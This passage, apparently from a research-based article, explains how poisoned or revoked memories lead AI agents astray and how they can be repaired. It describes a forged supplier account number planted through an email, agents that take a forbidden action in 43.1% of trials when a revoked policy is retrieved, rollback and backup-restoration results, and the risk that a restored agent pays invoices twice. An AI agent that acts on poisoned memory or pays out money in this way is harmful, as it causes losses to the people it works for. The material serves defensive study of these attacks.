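When the researchers wrote the mark directly into Graphiti and the altered Mem0, both systems still returned the revoked policy every time and ranked it above its replacement. The models took the forbidden action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. Telling them to disregard outdated facts reduced the rate only to 37.2%, since nothing in the retrieved text showed which policy was outdated. Filtering out revoked records before the models read them reduced the rate to zero.

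With its default settings, Mem0 withheld records marked as revoked, so Shen and colleagues go too far in concluding that no system enforces revocation by default. An owner who marks the forged account number as revoked should still run a search as the assistant would, to check whether the number comes back.

Filters can also remove the wrong record. An early version of the researchers' filter used the order of the search results to guess which of two conflicting policies was older. With a store that supplied no dates, the filter withheld the current policy and kept the revoked one, which raised the rate of forbidden actions from 0% to 100%. The final version keeps both records and reports the conflict.

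### Redoing the work and testing again

Cleaning the memory store doesn't correct answers the agent has already given. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called dependency-guided rollback, which repairs a faulty memory and traces its effects. The method keeps anything that has independent support and reruns only the affected steps that bear on the final answer.

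They tested it with GPT-4o on 150 constructed cases in shopping, travel and customer support. Poison caused 42 of the failures, and the others came from outdated records, another user's records or bad summaries. The researchers told each method below which memories were faulty, then checked the new answer. If it was right, they repeated the last request with the repaired store to see whether the failure came back.

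| Repair method | Correct new answer | Failure came back | Harmless memories kept | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 0% | 4.0 |
| Let a language model judge what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 100% | 9.8 |
| Rollback, rerunning only relevant steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 100% | 5.7 |
| Rollback, rerunning every repeatable step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 100% | 24.0 |

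Rollback gave the most correct answers, but more than a quarter of its repairs didn't last, mostly because of outdated records. Rerunning more steps made the repairs much more durable but took about four times as many model calls. For something as serious as a misdirected payment, the extra calls seem well worth it.

The method's check for independent support is also lenient. It keeps an item if even one unaffected source supports part of it. The check found support for 141 of 143 derived memories, and the method quarantined none. In the supplier example, the March summary also draws on genuine notes about other suppliers, so it could pass this check with the forged number still in it. Chae and colleagues object that the check also keeps a conclusion that depends on several facts when only one of them is still sound.

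When investigators know exactly what to delete, deletion usually works. Gao and colleagues removed the poison from the store and ran the search again, and more than 90% of the poisoned answers became correct for each of their three types of poison. A final test also needs to recreate the situation in which the poison acts, because a test that doesn't ask for a month-end report would miss an entry that affects only that report.

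### What a repair can't undo

Tracing and removing a poisoned memory does not recover the money, or private data that an agent has sent to an outsider. The firm can ask its bank to recall the payment, but the fraudster may have already withdrawn the money. Wang and colleagues say their rollback covers only the agent's own records. Safely rerunning a step that affects the outside world requires either a system that can be reset or an action that compensates for the first run.

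The owner might prefer to restore the whole memory from a backup made before the March email. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) reports that restoring from backups in protected storage worked against all eight attacks tested. An attack that also targeted the backups destroyed those the compromised agent could reach. Every successful restoration in the main tests also erased the one legitimate update made since the backup. The firm would likewise lose everything the assistant had learned since early March.

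Restoring an old state can also cause new harm. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) explains that a restored agent may repeat an earlier request in slightly different words, so the outside service treats it as new. After going back to March, the assistant might see April's other invoices as unpaid and pay them again. To prevent this, the runtime needs a record of irreversible actions that survives the restoration, and it must check that record before acting. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer any way to roll back an agent's state.
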